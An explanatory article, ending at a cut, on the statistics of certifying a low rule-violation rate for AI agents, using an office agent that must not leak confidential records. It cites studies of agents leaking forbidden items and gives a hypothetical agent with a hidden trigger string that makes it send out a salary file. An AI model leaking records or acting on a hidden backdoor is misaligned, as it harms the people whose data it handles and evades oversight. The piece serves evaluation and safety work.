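# How many human judgments it takes to certify that an AI system rarely breaks its rules

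## What a certificate of a low violation rate claims

Certifying a low violation rate means showing, by testing, that an AI system breaks a given rule less often than a stated limit. Factories have done something similar since the 1920s. An inspector draws a random sample from a lot, counts the defective items, and accepts the lot if the count is low enough. With an AI system, the items are pieces of behaviour, such as conversations or completed tasks, and the inspector is often a person who reads each one and decides whether it broke the rule. This is slow and expensive, and the most worrying failures may occur only once in many thousands of tasks. The practical question is how many of these judgments are needed to support the claim that a system rarely breaks the rule.

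Companies already base large decisions on tests of this kind, including whether to deploy a model, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Building strong safety evaluations* defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. A violation rate quantifies such a propensity for one rule at a time.

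### An office agent and its confidential records

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent that can search e-mail, chat, calendars and meeting notes, and that writes messages on an employee's behalf. The agent must not disclose confidential records to people who shouldn't see them. The company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent breaks this rule in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Running the agent on a task costs little, and so does asking a second AI model whether the result looks like a breach. A human reviewer needs five minutes per task, and the company would like to save that time.

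*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an office much like this one. In each of its 125 cases, an employee asks an agent to gather material and send it to somebody. In the standard set-up, the material holds four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. The nine models tested disclosed at least one forbidden item in between 16% (DeepSeek-R1) and 51% (Grok-3) of cases. These figures can't be used to estimate the rate in a real office today, because the models date from 2025 or before and every case put forbidden material within the agent's reach, which ordinary office work does not. They do suggest that an agent can break the rule without anyone acting maliciously, and that 1 in 10,000 is a demanding standard.

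Five minutes per task is an optimistic assumption. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators took about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 on a coding run, although they only had to check errors that an AI model had already flagged. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 800 human hours to obtain 1,019 reliably labelled runs of computer-using agents, or about 47 minutes per run, counting three independent readings and a further review of disputed cases.

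### Why the verdicts come from people

For some rules, a program can decide whether the agent broke them, so no human reviewers are needed and the only cost is computing. For example, τ-bench, one of the tests that Pisupati and colleagues drew on, grades customer-service agents partly by comparing the final state of a database with the correct state. A program can also search an outgoing message for an account number.

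Agents seldom disclose confidential information word for word. An agent that writes "they would probably settle for a bit under two million" has revealed a negotiating position without copying a line of the file. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of what agents acquire and reveal, therefore counts a paraphrase or an explicitly drawn inference as a disclosure. Whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on the recipient. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), sharing medical data with a physician may be proper, but sharing it with a bank's loan officer is not. A text search cannot tell the two apart unless somebody has first written down who may know what, and much of that exists only as custom. Fu and colleagues add that the custom differs between organisations.

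An AI model can read for meaning, and many evaluators now use a *model judge*, a model that labels an agent's work in place of a person. The one that Fu and colleagues used agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that fails in 16% of cases from one that fails in 51%. But when the violation rate is near 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless task in a hundred would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real violation. Someone still has to check which alarms are real and find the violations the judge missed.

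### The terms of a certificate

The *policy* is the AI system under test, treated as a rule that turns situations into actions or answers. It includes everything that shapes the system's behaviour, such as the model's standing instructions and its tools. When Fu and colleagues added an instruction to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases in which GPT-5 disclosed something fell from 28% to 21%. For a certificate, the same model with the added instruction counts as a second policy.

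A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy on one situation. For the office agent, it runs from the employee's request to the last message sent. A *violation* is a rollout that a correct and fully informed judge would say breaks the stated rule. A *human label* is one person's verdict on whether a rollout is a violation. People make mistakes, so a label is only evidence of whether the rollout is a violation.

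The choice of unit can change the violation rate. GPT-5 leaked 11% of the forbidden items in the simulated office, but it leaked at least one in 28% of the cases. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of forbidden items in a case from one to twelve, the share of items leaked fell while the share of cases with a leak rose, so a company could report progress or decline from the same runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a published example. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report omits how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

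The *violation rate*, p, is the probability that a rollout drawn from a stated distribution of use is a violation. A distribution of use describes which situations arise and how often, such as what share of requests are to summarise a meeting or to answer a customer. Nobody knows p, and a test can only estimate it from samples. The *target rate*, ε, is the rate that the test must show p to be below, here 0.0001. The *confidence* is 1 − δ, where δ is the largest allowed chance that a policy with a violation rate at or above the target passes the test. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

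A *certificate* states that p is below ε at confidence 1 − δ, for a named policy and a named distribution of use. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives an example of such a claim, that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts likely to elicit harm. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, runs the system on each, counts the safe responses, and uses the count to compute an interval that should contain the true probability.

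The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a policy which passed is good. That chance also depends on which policies were submitted. If every submitted policy has a violation rate at or above the target, every policy that passes is bad, even if few pass. A company that keeps resubmitting slightly altered versions of a bad policy will eventually get one through. Kaur deals with this by working in odds. A clean result multiplies the odds that a policy is unsafe by some factor below one, so the final odds depend on the odds before the test.

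### Finding, estimating and bounding

People who test AI systems for safety may be trying to find a violation, estimate how often violations happen, or put an upper bound on the rate, and a certificate needs the upper bound.

Engineers who test aircraft, cars and other physical systems have formal names for the first two jobs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines *falsification* as the search for any sequence of events in which the system breaks its specification, and *failure probability estimation* as computing the probability of failure when events follow a stated probability model. In AI, falsification is mostly done by *red teams*, groups of people who attack a system to see what they can make it do.

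Suppose a company wants its office agents to disclose confidential information in at most one in ten thousand ordinary tasks. Agent A sends out the salary file whenever a request contains a certain string of nonsense characters, and never discloses anything otherwise. The string turns up in one in ten million ordinary tasks, so A's violation rate is a thousand times below the target. Agent B has no such trigger, but in about one in a thousand ordinary tasks it copies a confidential figure from a long set of meeting notes into a summary, so its rate is ten times above the target. A red team spends a week trying clever attacks on both agents and breaks only A. Judged by that search, B looks safer, even though it violates the rule far more often in ordinary work.

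That week, the team showed that A can be made to hand over the file, but it did not measure a violation rate for either agent. The finding matters a great deal if an attacker might learn the string, and Kaur points out that a tester learns almost nothing from a clean run about whether A can be made to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may still be high when a red team identifies none, and that results vary with the team's members, its instructions, and the number of attack rounds. Automated search can miss failures too, because it tends to settle on a single one, perhaps the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

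Estimating and bounding are more closely related, but a test can do well at one and badly at the other. Suppose reviewers read 520 randomly drawn rollouts and find no violations. The natural estimate of the rate is zero, which nobody should believe. The upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, by Kaur's calculation. That bound is valid and informative, but it is far above 1 in 10,000. A policy that breaks the rule once in a thousand rollouts would also show no violations in a sample of 520 about 59% of the time.

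Comparing two policies' violation rates is often harder than certifying that one policy's rate is below 1%, and it can take more rollouts. By Kaur's figures, if a test requires 299 clean rollouts, a policy with a 1% violation rate will pass no more than 5% of the time. Reliably detecting that one policy has half the violation rate of another whose rate is 1% takes about 3,679 rollouts from each.

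### Passing a bad policy and failing a good one

A test can go wrong by passing a policy whose violation rate is at or above the target, or by failing one whose rate is below it. Factory inspectors call the first error the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk, after the party each one harms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which covers the certification of language models with imperfect judges, puts the burden of proof on the policy. The tester assumes that the true failure rate exceeds the threshold, and certifies the policy only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

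A certificate's confidence level limits only the chance of passing a bad policy. A test that failed every policy would meet that limit but be useless. The chance of failing a good policy needs its own limit, because without one a test can often fail good policies. In the simplest test for the office agent, the company draws 29,956 rollouts at random and issues the certificate if reviewers find no violations. That is the smallest number of rollouts for which an agent exactly at the target rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. An agent with a violation rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, would still fail about 78% of the time.

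### Counting rollouts and counting labels

The *sample complexity* of a test is the number of rollouts it needs. Its *query complexity* is the number of human labels it needs when it may choose which rollouts to have judged. In the simplest test the two are equal, since every rollout goes to a reviewer. For the office agent that means 29,956 readings of five minutes each, or about 2,500 hours, well over a year of one person's full-time work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, paid its annotators $50 an hour. At that price the bill is about $125,000, for one rule and one version of the agent, with a single reader per rollout. (The study itself had three people label each of 200 runs and took the majority verdict.)

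Rollouts are much easier to get than human labels, so a test that used ten times as many rollouts and a tenth of the labels would be far easier to run. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows how such a trade can work, using online comments rather than violations. An AI model's labels for a large body of comments showed a rising trend, while human raters' labels showed a falling one. Under the paper's method, humans mostly label the comments that could move the trend and whose labels are hardest to predict. The method picks comments at random with known probabilities, then weights each human label by one over the comment's probability of being picked. This corrects the model's errors on average, however bad the model is. About a thousand human labels were enough to settle the direction of the trend.

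The figure of a thousand does not apply to the office agent. Every comment in a large collection contributes to a trend, whereas a violation rate near 1 in 10,000 depends on a handful of rollouts that the model judge may have labeled harmless. Whether the company can use far fewer labels than rollouts therefore depends on what it is willing to assume about the judge.

### The policy tested and the distribution sampled

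A certificate covers only the policy that the company tested, under the distribution of use from which it drew the rollouts. Kaur argues that clean rollouts from one distribution, however many, put no upper bound on the violation rate under another, unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two. For example, an agent might break its rules in only one kind of situation, which almost never comes up in the test but comes up nearly every time in real use. The agent would almost certainly pass the test, even though it would break its rules nearly every time in real use.

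The simulated office provides a milder and more likely example. Fu and colleagues changed the employees' requests so that they listed relevant sources for the agent, as a helpful colleague might, without checking which were sensitive. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, although the agent itself had not changed. A certificate based on the shorter requests would have been correct for those requests, but of little use to a company whose staff list sources in theirs.

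*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory work, where a drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung-cancer cells may do nothing to a third. The result applies only to the cells tested, and any broader claim needs more evidence. With an AI agent, the conditions tested can also change. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction makes a new policy, and people use the agent differently as they learn what it will do. Agent A's violation rate, for example, stayed at one in ten million only as long as nobody knew the string.

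## Random tests of fixed size

Once a company has chosen the policy and the distribution of use to test, the simplest method is to fix a number of rollouts in advance, draw them at random, and have a person judge each one. This requires no assumptions about a model judge, but it does assume that the rollouts are independent draws, that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, and that nobody changes the sample size after seeing some of the results. The target rate, the confidence level and the number of violations the company will tolerate in the sample then determine how many labels it needs.

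### Allowing no violations

Suppose the office agent's violation rate is exactly ε, so that it only just deserves to fail. Each rollout is clean with probability 1 − ε, and n independent rollouts are all clean with probability (1 − ε)^n. A worse agent has a smaller chance of a clean record, so a cap on this one probability covers every policy that ought to fail. The company therefore needs

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (−ln(1 − ε)).

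When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so n is about ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 2.996, so the company needs about 3/ε clean rollouts. Equivalently, n clean rollouts put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of agents that act in sequence, traces bounds of this kind to work published in 1934 and 1983. Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if a side effect never appeared among the n patients in a trial, they take 3/n as the upper limit on its frequency. The article notes that this can overstate the frequency of an unseen side effect. This is expected, because 3/n is an upper bound and is large whenever the trial is small.

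The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses the formula to plan how many samples its inspectors take. The table in its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* gives the number of samples needed for a given chance of catching at least one violation. For a 95% chance, it lists 300 samples if 1% of the population is in violation and 2,995 if 0.1% is. It highlights a sample of 800, which has a 99.97% chance of catching a violation if the rate is 1%, but only a 55% chance if the rate is 0.1%.

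The table below applies the formula at 95% confidence, assuming that each rollout takes five minutes to read, reading costs $50 an hour, and a working year is 1,800 hours.

| Target rate | Clean rollouts, all read by a person | Reviewer hours | Reviewer-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 | 0.01 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 | 0.14 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 | 1.4 | $125,000 |
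| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 24,964 | 14 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 249,644 | 139 | $12.5 million |

Annotators in *Counsel* spent 20 minutes on a customer-service run. At that rate, the test in the 1-in-10,000 row would take one reviewer about five and a half years. The office agent's test needs 1.7 times as many judgments as the 17,428 that three researchers made in total to check the data in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that calls language models.

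A stricter target raises the number of labels needed in proportion, but extra confidence requires comparatively few more, because the number depends on δ only through its logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts the risk of passing a bad agent fifty-fold and raises the number of labels from 29,956 to 69,075. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. A computer might manage that for a fast program, but people who spent five minutes reading each run would need about 139,000 years of work.

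### When reviewers find a violation

A zero-violation test allows no failures. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) certifies a system that has to keep exact track of a very long series of events. It tests the system on windows of about 43,700 events, and a window passes only if the system reads every event correctly. With 299 flawless windows, the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.990031, just above 99%. A single failure among the 299 would lower the bound to 0.984. A test that allows one failure needs 473 windows to keep the bound above 99%.

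Those figures come from the exact binomial bound, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. If reviewers find k violations in n rollouts, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would turn up with probability exactly δ:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ (n choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

The equation has no simple solution for most k, but the answer is a quantile of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute (Scholz, 2007, *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*). In one of Scholz's examples, 12 events in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and a 95% upper bound of 1.21%. When k = 0, the bound reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n), from which the rule of three follows.

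For rare violations, the bound is close to a multiplier divided by n, where the multiplier depends only on k and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the first few multipliers are:

| Violations found | Upper bound on the rate | Labels needed for 1 in 10,000 | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 29,956 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 | 3.6 |
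| 4 | 9.15/n | 91,500 | 4.2 |

The company has to pick its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 29,956 rollouts, finds one violation, and then continues to 47,400 in the hope of finding no more. An agent exactly at the target rate then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound to limit false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, also requires the tester to fix the size of the audit beforehand, or to use a sequential procedure with its own limits if the results determine when the audit stops.

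When a test finds no violations, people are also tempted to report a rate lower than the bound. Scholz describes a common practice of pretending that the next trial would have been the first failure, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 1). That is not an unreasonable guess at the true rate, but it carries only 63% confidence as an upper bound.

### Formulas that don't suit rare violations

Some other standard formulas give far too many labels, and others give too few. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a common default in machine-learning theory, the chance that the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 falls short of its true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). If reviewers find no violations, the sample average is zero, and the upper bound on the violation rate is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Lowering this bound to ε takes n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) labels.

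With ε at 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 150 million labels, or some 6,900 reviewer-years, which is 5,000 times the exact answer. The inequality is correct, but it is loose here because it has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including a coin toss, which has a variance of 0.25. A violation that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts has a variance of only about 0.0001, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take this into account. The excess grows as the target gets stricter, since 1/ε² grows faster than 1/ε. At 1 in 100, the bound requires only fifty times as many labels as the exact answer. Hoeffding's bound is useful where reviewers give graded scores and the average is somewhere in the middle, but a company that relied on it here would conclude that certification was hopeless, when it actually takes a year and a half of reading.

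The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, errs in the other direction. With no violations, the rate and its standard error are both zero, so ten clean rollouts would "certify" any target. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a better approximation due to Wilson, but warns that approximate limits may not be accurate enough when failures are very few. With a one-sided Wilson bound, the office agent would be certified after about 27,050 clean rollouts, and an agent whose true violation rate was exactly at the target would pass 6.7% of the time.

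Statisticians disagree about whether that matters. Agresti and Coull argued in 1998 that the exact bounds are wider than necessary, and that methods whose coverage is right on average are better. Scholz, who has accidents and defects in mind, objects that a good average can hide poor coverage at particular rates. For a certificate, Scholz has the stronger case, because the company promises that a bad policy passes at most 5% of the time. The exact bound guarantees this at every rate and requires about 10% more labels.

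### Acceptance sampling and its two risks

The exact bound limits only the consumer's risk, the chance of passing bad work. The theory that also accounts for the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting good work, came from telephone manufacturing. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) asked how much inspection a factory needs before it ships a batch of parts, called a lot. Its method, like a certificate, limits the chance that a bad lot will pass but not the share of delivered lots that are bad.

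In this theory, a *sampling plan* is a pair of numbers, (n, c). The inspector examines n items and accepts the lot if no more than c are defective. Many pairs give the same consumer's risk, so the choice between them depends on the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting good work. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compare seven plans for lots of 1,000 pieces. Each accepts a lot with 3% defective pieces one time in ten. If the factory normally runs at 0.45% defective, the plan that allows no defects needs only 75 pieces but rejects 29% of ordinary lots. The plan that allows two defects needs 170 pieces and rejects 4%. Because the factory had to inspect every piece of a rejected lot, the larger sample required less inspection overall, an average of 205 pieces per lot instead of 340.

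These plans spread quickly, greatly helped by the wartime need to check military supplies, and developed into a US military standard, as *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts. An AI company can use the same plans, but when a good agent fails the test, there is no "rest of the lot" to inspect. The company must change the agent or argue for another test, and pay for new labels either way.

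The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan shows the chance of acceptance at every defect rate. For the plan (52, 3), NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives a chance of 99.8% for lots with 1% defective, 74% at 5%, and 22% at 10%. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, and so closer to that of a perfect test, which would drop straight from 100% to zero at the target defect rate.

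In the zero-violation test, if a policy at the target violation rate passes with probability δ, a policy at r times that rate passes with probability about δ^r. With δ = 0.05, a policy at half the target rate passes with probability about √0.05, or 22%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives exact values that agree with this approximation. A test that requires zero violations to show a rate below 1% passes a process running at 0.5% with probability 0.223, and a test set at 0.5% passes a process running at 1% with probability 0.0025.

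The table applies this to the office agent under three plans, each with a consumer's risk of 5% at 1 in 10,000.

| True violation rate | 29,956 labels, none allowed | 63,000 labels, 2 allowed | 314,000 labels, 22 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% pass | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.03% | nearly 0% |

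An agent with a tenth of the target violation rate still fails the zero-violation test about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a rate 58 times lower than the target, or about 1 in 584,000. A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent is at half the target rate rather than at the target rate. By Kaur's formula, 29,956 clean rollouts multiply the odds that it is at the target rate by 0.22. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, there is still about an 18% chance that the agent is at the target rate.

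### The price of passing good agents

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, describe a search for the smallest plan that holds both risks within their limits. It starts with c = 0 and computes the smallest n that controls the consumer's risk and the largest n that controls the producer's risk. If the first is no larger than the second, the search ends; otherwise it raises c by one and repeats.

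Suppose the company wants both risks at 5%, with the producer's risk set for an agent at half the target rate. If no violations are allowed, the consumer's risk requires at least 29,956 rollouts and the producer's risk requires at most 1,025, so no plan meets both. Each additional violation allowed raises both limits, but it raises the producer's by a larger factor. The producer's limit first exceeds the consumer's at c = 22, with n at about 31.4/ε. For the office agent that is about 314,000 labels, more than ten times as many as in the zero-violation test. The reading would take about 26,200 hours, or 14.5 reviewer-years, and cost $1.3 million. In that many rollouts, an agent at half the target rate would commit about 16 violations, and an agent at the target rate about 31.

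The test needs this many labels mostly because the good agent's violation rate is so close to the target. If the company only needs the test to usually pass an agent at a tenth of the target rate, the plan that allows two violations is enough, and it takes 63,000 labels. For an agent at a fifth of the target, the plan that allows four violations is enough, with 91,500 labels. An agent at three-quarters of the target needs roughly 1.5 million. It is usually cheaper to make an agent much better than the target before testing than to pay for a test that can show it is slightly better.

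Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to people's work rather than AI behaviour, testing whether batches of human-labelled data contained too many mistakes. They found that it could need up to 50% fewer inspections than a confidence interval around the error rate, with the largest savings coming from plans that can stop early. In simulations on two real data sets with strict requirements, plans of fixed size needed 585 and 682 inspections, while the smaller of the two confidence-interval designs needed 803 and 992. With looser requirements, the fixed plan saved ten inspections out of 288 on one data set and needed 45 more than the confidence-interval design on the other.

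The office agent's tester cannot make the same saving again, because the tests in this section already give only a verdict of accept or reject. The saving comes from dropping the harder task of estimating an interval of a given width. Klie and colleagues were also looking for error rates of a few per cent, where a few hundred inspections provide a lot of information.

### Several rules at once

A reviewer who reads a rollout for leaks can check other rules at the same time, such as a ban on deleting files. If ten rules share the same 29,956 rollouts, and the company issues a separate certificate for each rule with no recorded violations, each rule carries its own 5% risk of a false certificate. An agent whose violation rate is exactly at the target for all ten rules would receive at least one false certificate about 40% of the time, if violations of different rules occur independently.

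The usual fix is the *union bound*. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however they depend on each other. A company with K rules can therefore allow each a risk of δ/K, and the number of rollouts becomes ln(K/δ)/ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000, ten rules need about 53,000 rollouts and a hundred need about 76,000. Because the number grows only logarithmically with K, adding a rule adds little work beyond the extra minutes it takes to check. *RubricWorld* (2026), which presents a method for revising the instructions that AI graders follow, gives an illustrative case in which certifying one revision takes four statements, one about improvement and three that limit harm, at an overall δ of 0.05. If the four share the risk equally, showing that a revision spoils no more than 8% of good grades takes 53 cases without a spoiled grade,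 compared with 36 if that were the only statement.

The company can avoid the extra rollouts by issuing one certificate for all ten rules, and only if all ten records are clean. Then 29,956 rollouts are enough, because an agent that breaks any one rule at or above the target rate will have a clean record on that rule at most 5% of the time. However, good agents will often fail. An agent that breaks each of ten rules once in 200,000 tasks, never two together, breaks some rule once in 20,000 tasks and passes only 22% of the time. Plans that allow some violations need more care, because pooling treats all violations alike. Dodge and Romig accepted a pooled count only for defects of about the same seriousness. Under a pooled limit of 22, an agent could wipe 22 databases and still pass if it committed no other violations.

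The same arithmetic applies to repeated submissions. If a company tests 14 successive versions of its agent, each breaking its rules at exactly the target rate, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The company can keep that chance to 5% by deciding beforehand how many versions it will submit and dividing the 5% among them.

### Rollouts that resemble one another

The formula (1 − ε)^n is valid only if the rollouts are independent. Testers often give up independence to save effort, for instance by writing 2,996 office situations and running the agent ten times on each. That gives 29,960 rollouts, slightly more than the test requires. But suppose the agent leaks every time in one situation out of 10,000 and never in the others. Nine of the ten runs in each situation add no information, and the agent has a 74% chance of a clean record instead of the 5% it would have with independent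 rollouts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with a *design effect*. If each situation supplies m rollouts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts from the same situation, the effective sample size is the nominal size divided by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten rollouts per situation and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and certifying the office agent takes about 57,000 labels. With a correlation of 1, it takes nearly 300,000. A clean record contains no violations from which to estimate ρ, so the tester has to assume a value or take one from elsewhere.

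It is safer to draw a fresh situation for every rollout, or to count each group of related rollouts as one unit. *Learning to Read Events* does the latter, because errors within a window may depend on each other. Its 299 windows hold about 13 million events, and treating those events as independent trials would give a very tight but unjustified bound on the error rate per event. Klie and colleagues similarly advise sampling whole sentences or images when checking labels, rather than the individual phrases or objects inside them. *Two Conformal Constructions* mentions less visible dependence, between documents by the same author and between prompts derived from a common original. In an office, a hundred tasks that all draw on one badly filed folder would also be dependent.

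Dependence also limits what a company can gain by testing safeguards separately. Suppose a leak happens only if the agent writes something confidential and an outgoing filter misses it, and each part has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three bounds each failure rate at 3 in 10,000. Multiplying the two bounds would give about 1 in 11 million if the failures were independent, but the filter may fail in the same cases as the agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a bound that holds under any such dependence, but it only adds the two sets of tests together. This gives 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, which is no better than the bound from 20,000 tests of the whole system without a failure.

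### Closed batches and rollouts nobody needs to read

Auditing a fixed batch of past records, like inspecting a finished factory lot, takes fewer labels, because each rollout that reviewers read leaves one fewer that might contain an undetected violation. For example, a company might want to show that fewer than 5 of last month's 50,000 tasks were violations. If the batch held five violations, a random sample of n would miss all of them with probability of about (1 − n/50,000)^5, which approximates the exact hypergeometric calculation. This probability falls to 5% at about 22,500 labels instead of 29,956. In a batch of a million with the same violation rate, the reduction is under 2%. The audit covers only last month's tasks, so a certificate for future rollouts still needs the full 29,956 labels.

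A company can also save labels by proving that some rollouts cannot be violations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that formal reasoning has shown to be correct except on a share w of its inputs. Only that share needs testing, so the number of runs falls to w times the original. For the office agent, suppose access logs prove that in 60% of tasks it never touched anything confidential. The company would still draw 29,956 random rollouts, but reviewers would read only the other 12,000 or so, and the certificate would be as strong as before. This works only if the logs rule out a leak in the unread tasks. If they only make one unlikely, those tasks could still contain enough violations to put the agent over the target by themselves.

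## Tests that can stop early

Under the plan that allows 22 violations in 314,000 rollouts, reviewers can stop as soon as they find the 23rd, because the agent has already failed. They can likewise end a zero-violation test at the first violation. That test then takes about 9,500 labels on average, instead of 29,956, for an agent exactly at the target rate, and about 1,000 for an agent at ten times the target. Stopping this way doesn't change any agent's chance of passing. It saves labels only on agents that fail, since an agent can't pass until reviewers have labeled every rollout.

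### Wald's test

Passing good agents early requires a different kind of test. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the standard one, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which factories used for quality control. The company chooses a violation rate that should fail, here ε, and a lower rate that should pass, here ε/2. After each label, it computes the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of all the labels so far if the rate were ε/2, divided by their probability if the rate were ε. Each clean rollout multiplies the ratio by (1 − ε/2)/(1 − ε), or about 1 + ε/2, and each violation halves it.

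The company stops the test and certifies the agent once the ratio rises to (1 − β)/δ, or stops and fails it once the ratio falls to β/(1 − δ), where δ is the consumer's risk and β is the producer's risk. With both risks at 5%, these boundaries are 19 and 1/19. An agent that never breaks the rule passes after 2 ln 19/ε labels, or about 5.9/ε. For the office agent, that is 58,900 labels, and each violation adds about 13,900 more. Five violations in the first 10,400 rollouts are enough to fail it.

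*Wald's equation* gives the average number of labels the test needs as the average final value of the ratio's logarithm divided by its average change per label. The logarithm rises by about ε/2 with each label that records no violation and drops by ln 2 with each violation. At a true rate of ε/2, the average change is therefore about ε/2 − (ε/2) ln 2, or 0.153ε. The test ends at +2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.153ε gives about 17/ε labels. At a true rate of ε, the average change is −0.193ε and the test takes about 14/ε labels. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents after they have been changed, also uses Wald's equation.

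| True violation rate | Average labels | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|
| No violations at all | 59,000 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20,000 (ε/2) | 173,000 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 13,900 | 250,000 | 11.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 (ε) | 137,000 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The fixed-size plan with the same two risks takes 314,000 labels and 14.5 reviewer-years whatever the true rate is. Wald's test saves an average of 45% of that when the true rate is ε/2 and 56% when it is ε. It saves least for agents between the two rates, where the evidence drifts toward neither boundary. By chance, a test can also run well past 314,000 labels. The company can set a cap in advance and refuse the certificate if the test reaches it, which fails more good agents but cannot pass more bad ones.

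These averages are approximate, because each violation halves the ratio, and a ratio that crosses the lower boundary usually lands some way past it. Failing an agent therefore takes somewhat longer than the equation predicts. A good agent fails slightly less than 5% of the time, but an agent at the target rate passes slightly more than 5% of the time, though never more than 5.3%. Raising the upper boundary from 19 to 20 brings the chance of passing an agent at the target rate back under 5%, but an agent with a clean record then needs about 1,000 more labels to pass.

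Like the fixed-size plans, Wald's test assumes that rollouts are independent. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard with ready-made plans, similarly assumes that faults are independent. If one fault in an item may come with others, the standard recommends judging the item simply as good or bad.

### Why the number still grows as 1/ε

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two risks needs fewer labels on average when the true rate is either of the two being tested. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, gives the general limit on the number of observations as about ln(1/δ) divided by the *divergence* between the two hypotheses, which measures how well one observation tells them apart on average. For rates of ε/2 and ε, the divergence is about 0.15ε, so a target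 ten times stricter makes each label about a tenth as informative under any stopping rule.

Even an agent with a perfect record needs at least 29,956 clean rollouts to be certified. An agent at the target rate has more than a 5% chance of producing any shorter clean record, so certifying agents on such a record would mean certifying that agent more than 5% of the time. Stopping early can bring the number of rollouts a two-risk test needs down toward 3/ε, but not below it.

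### Checking an ordinary test as it runs

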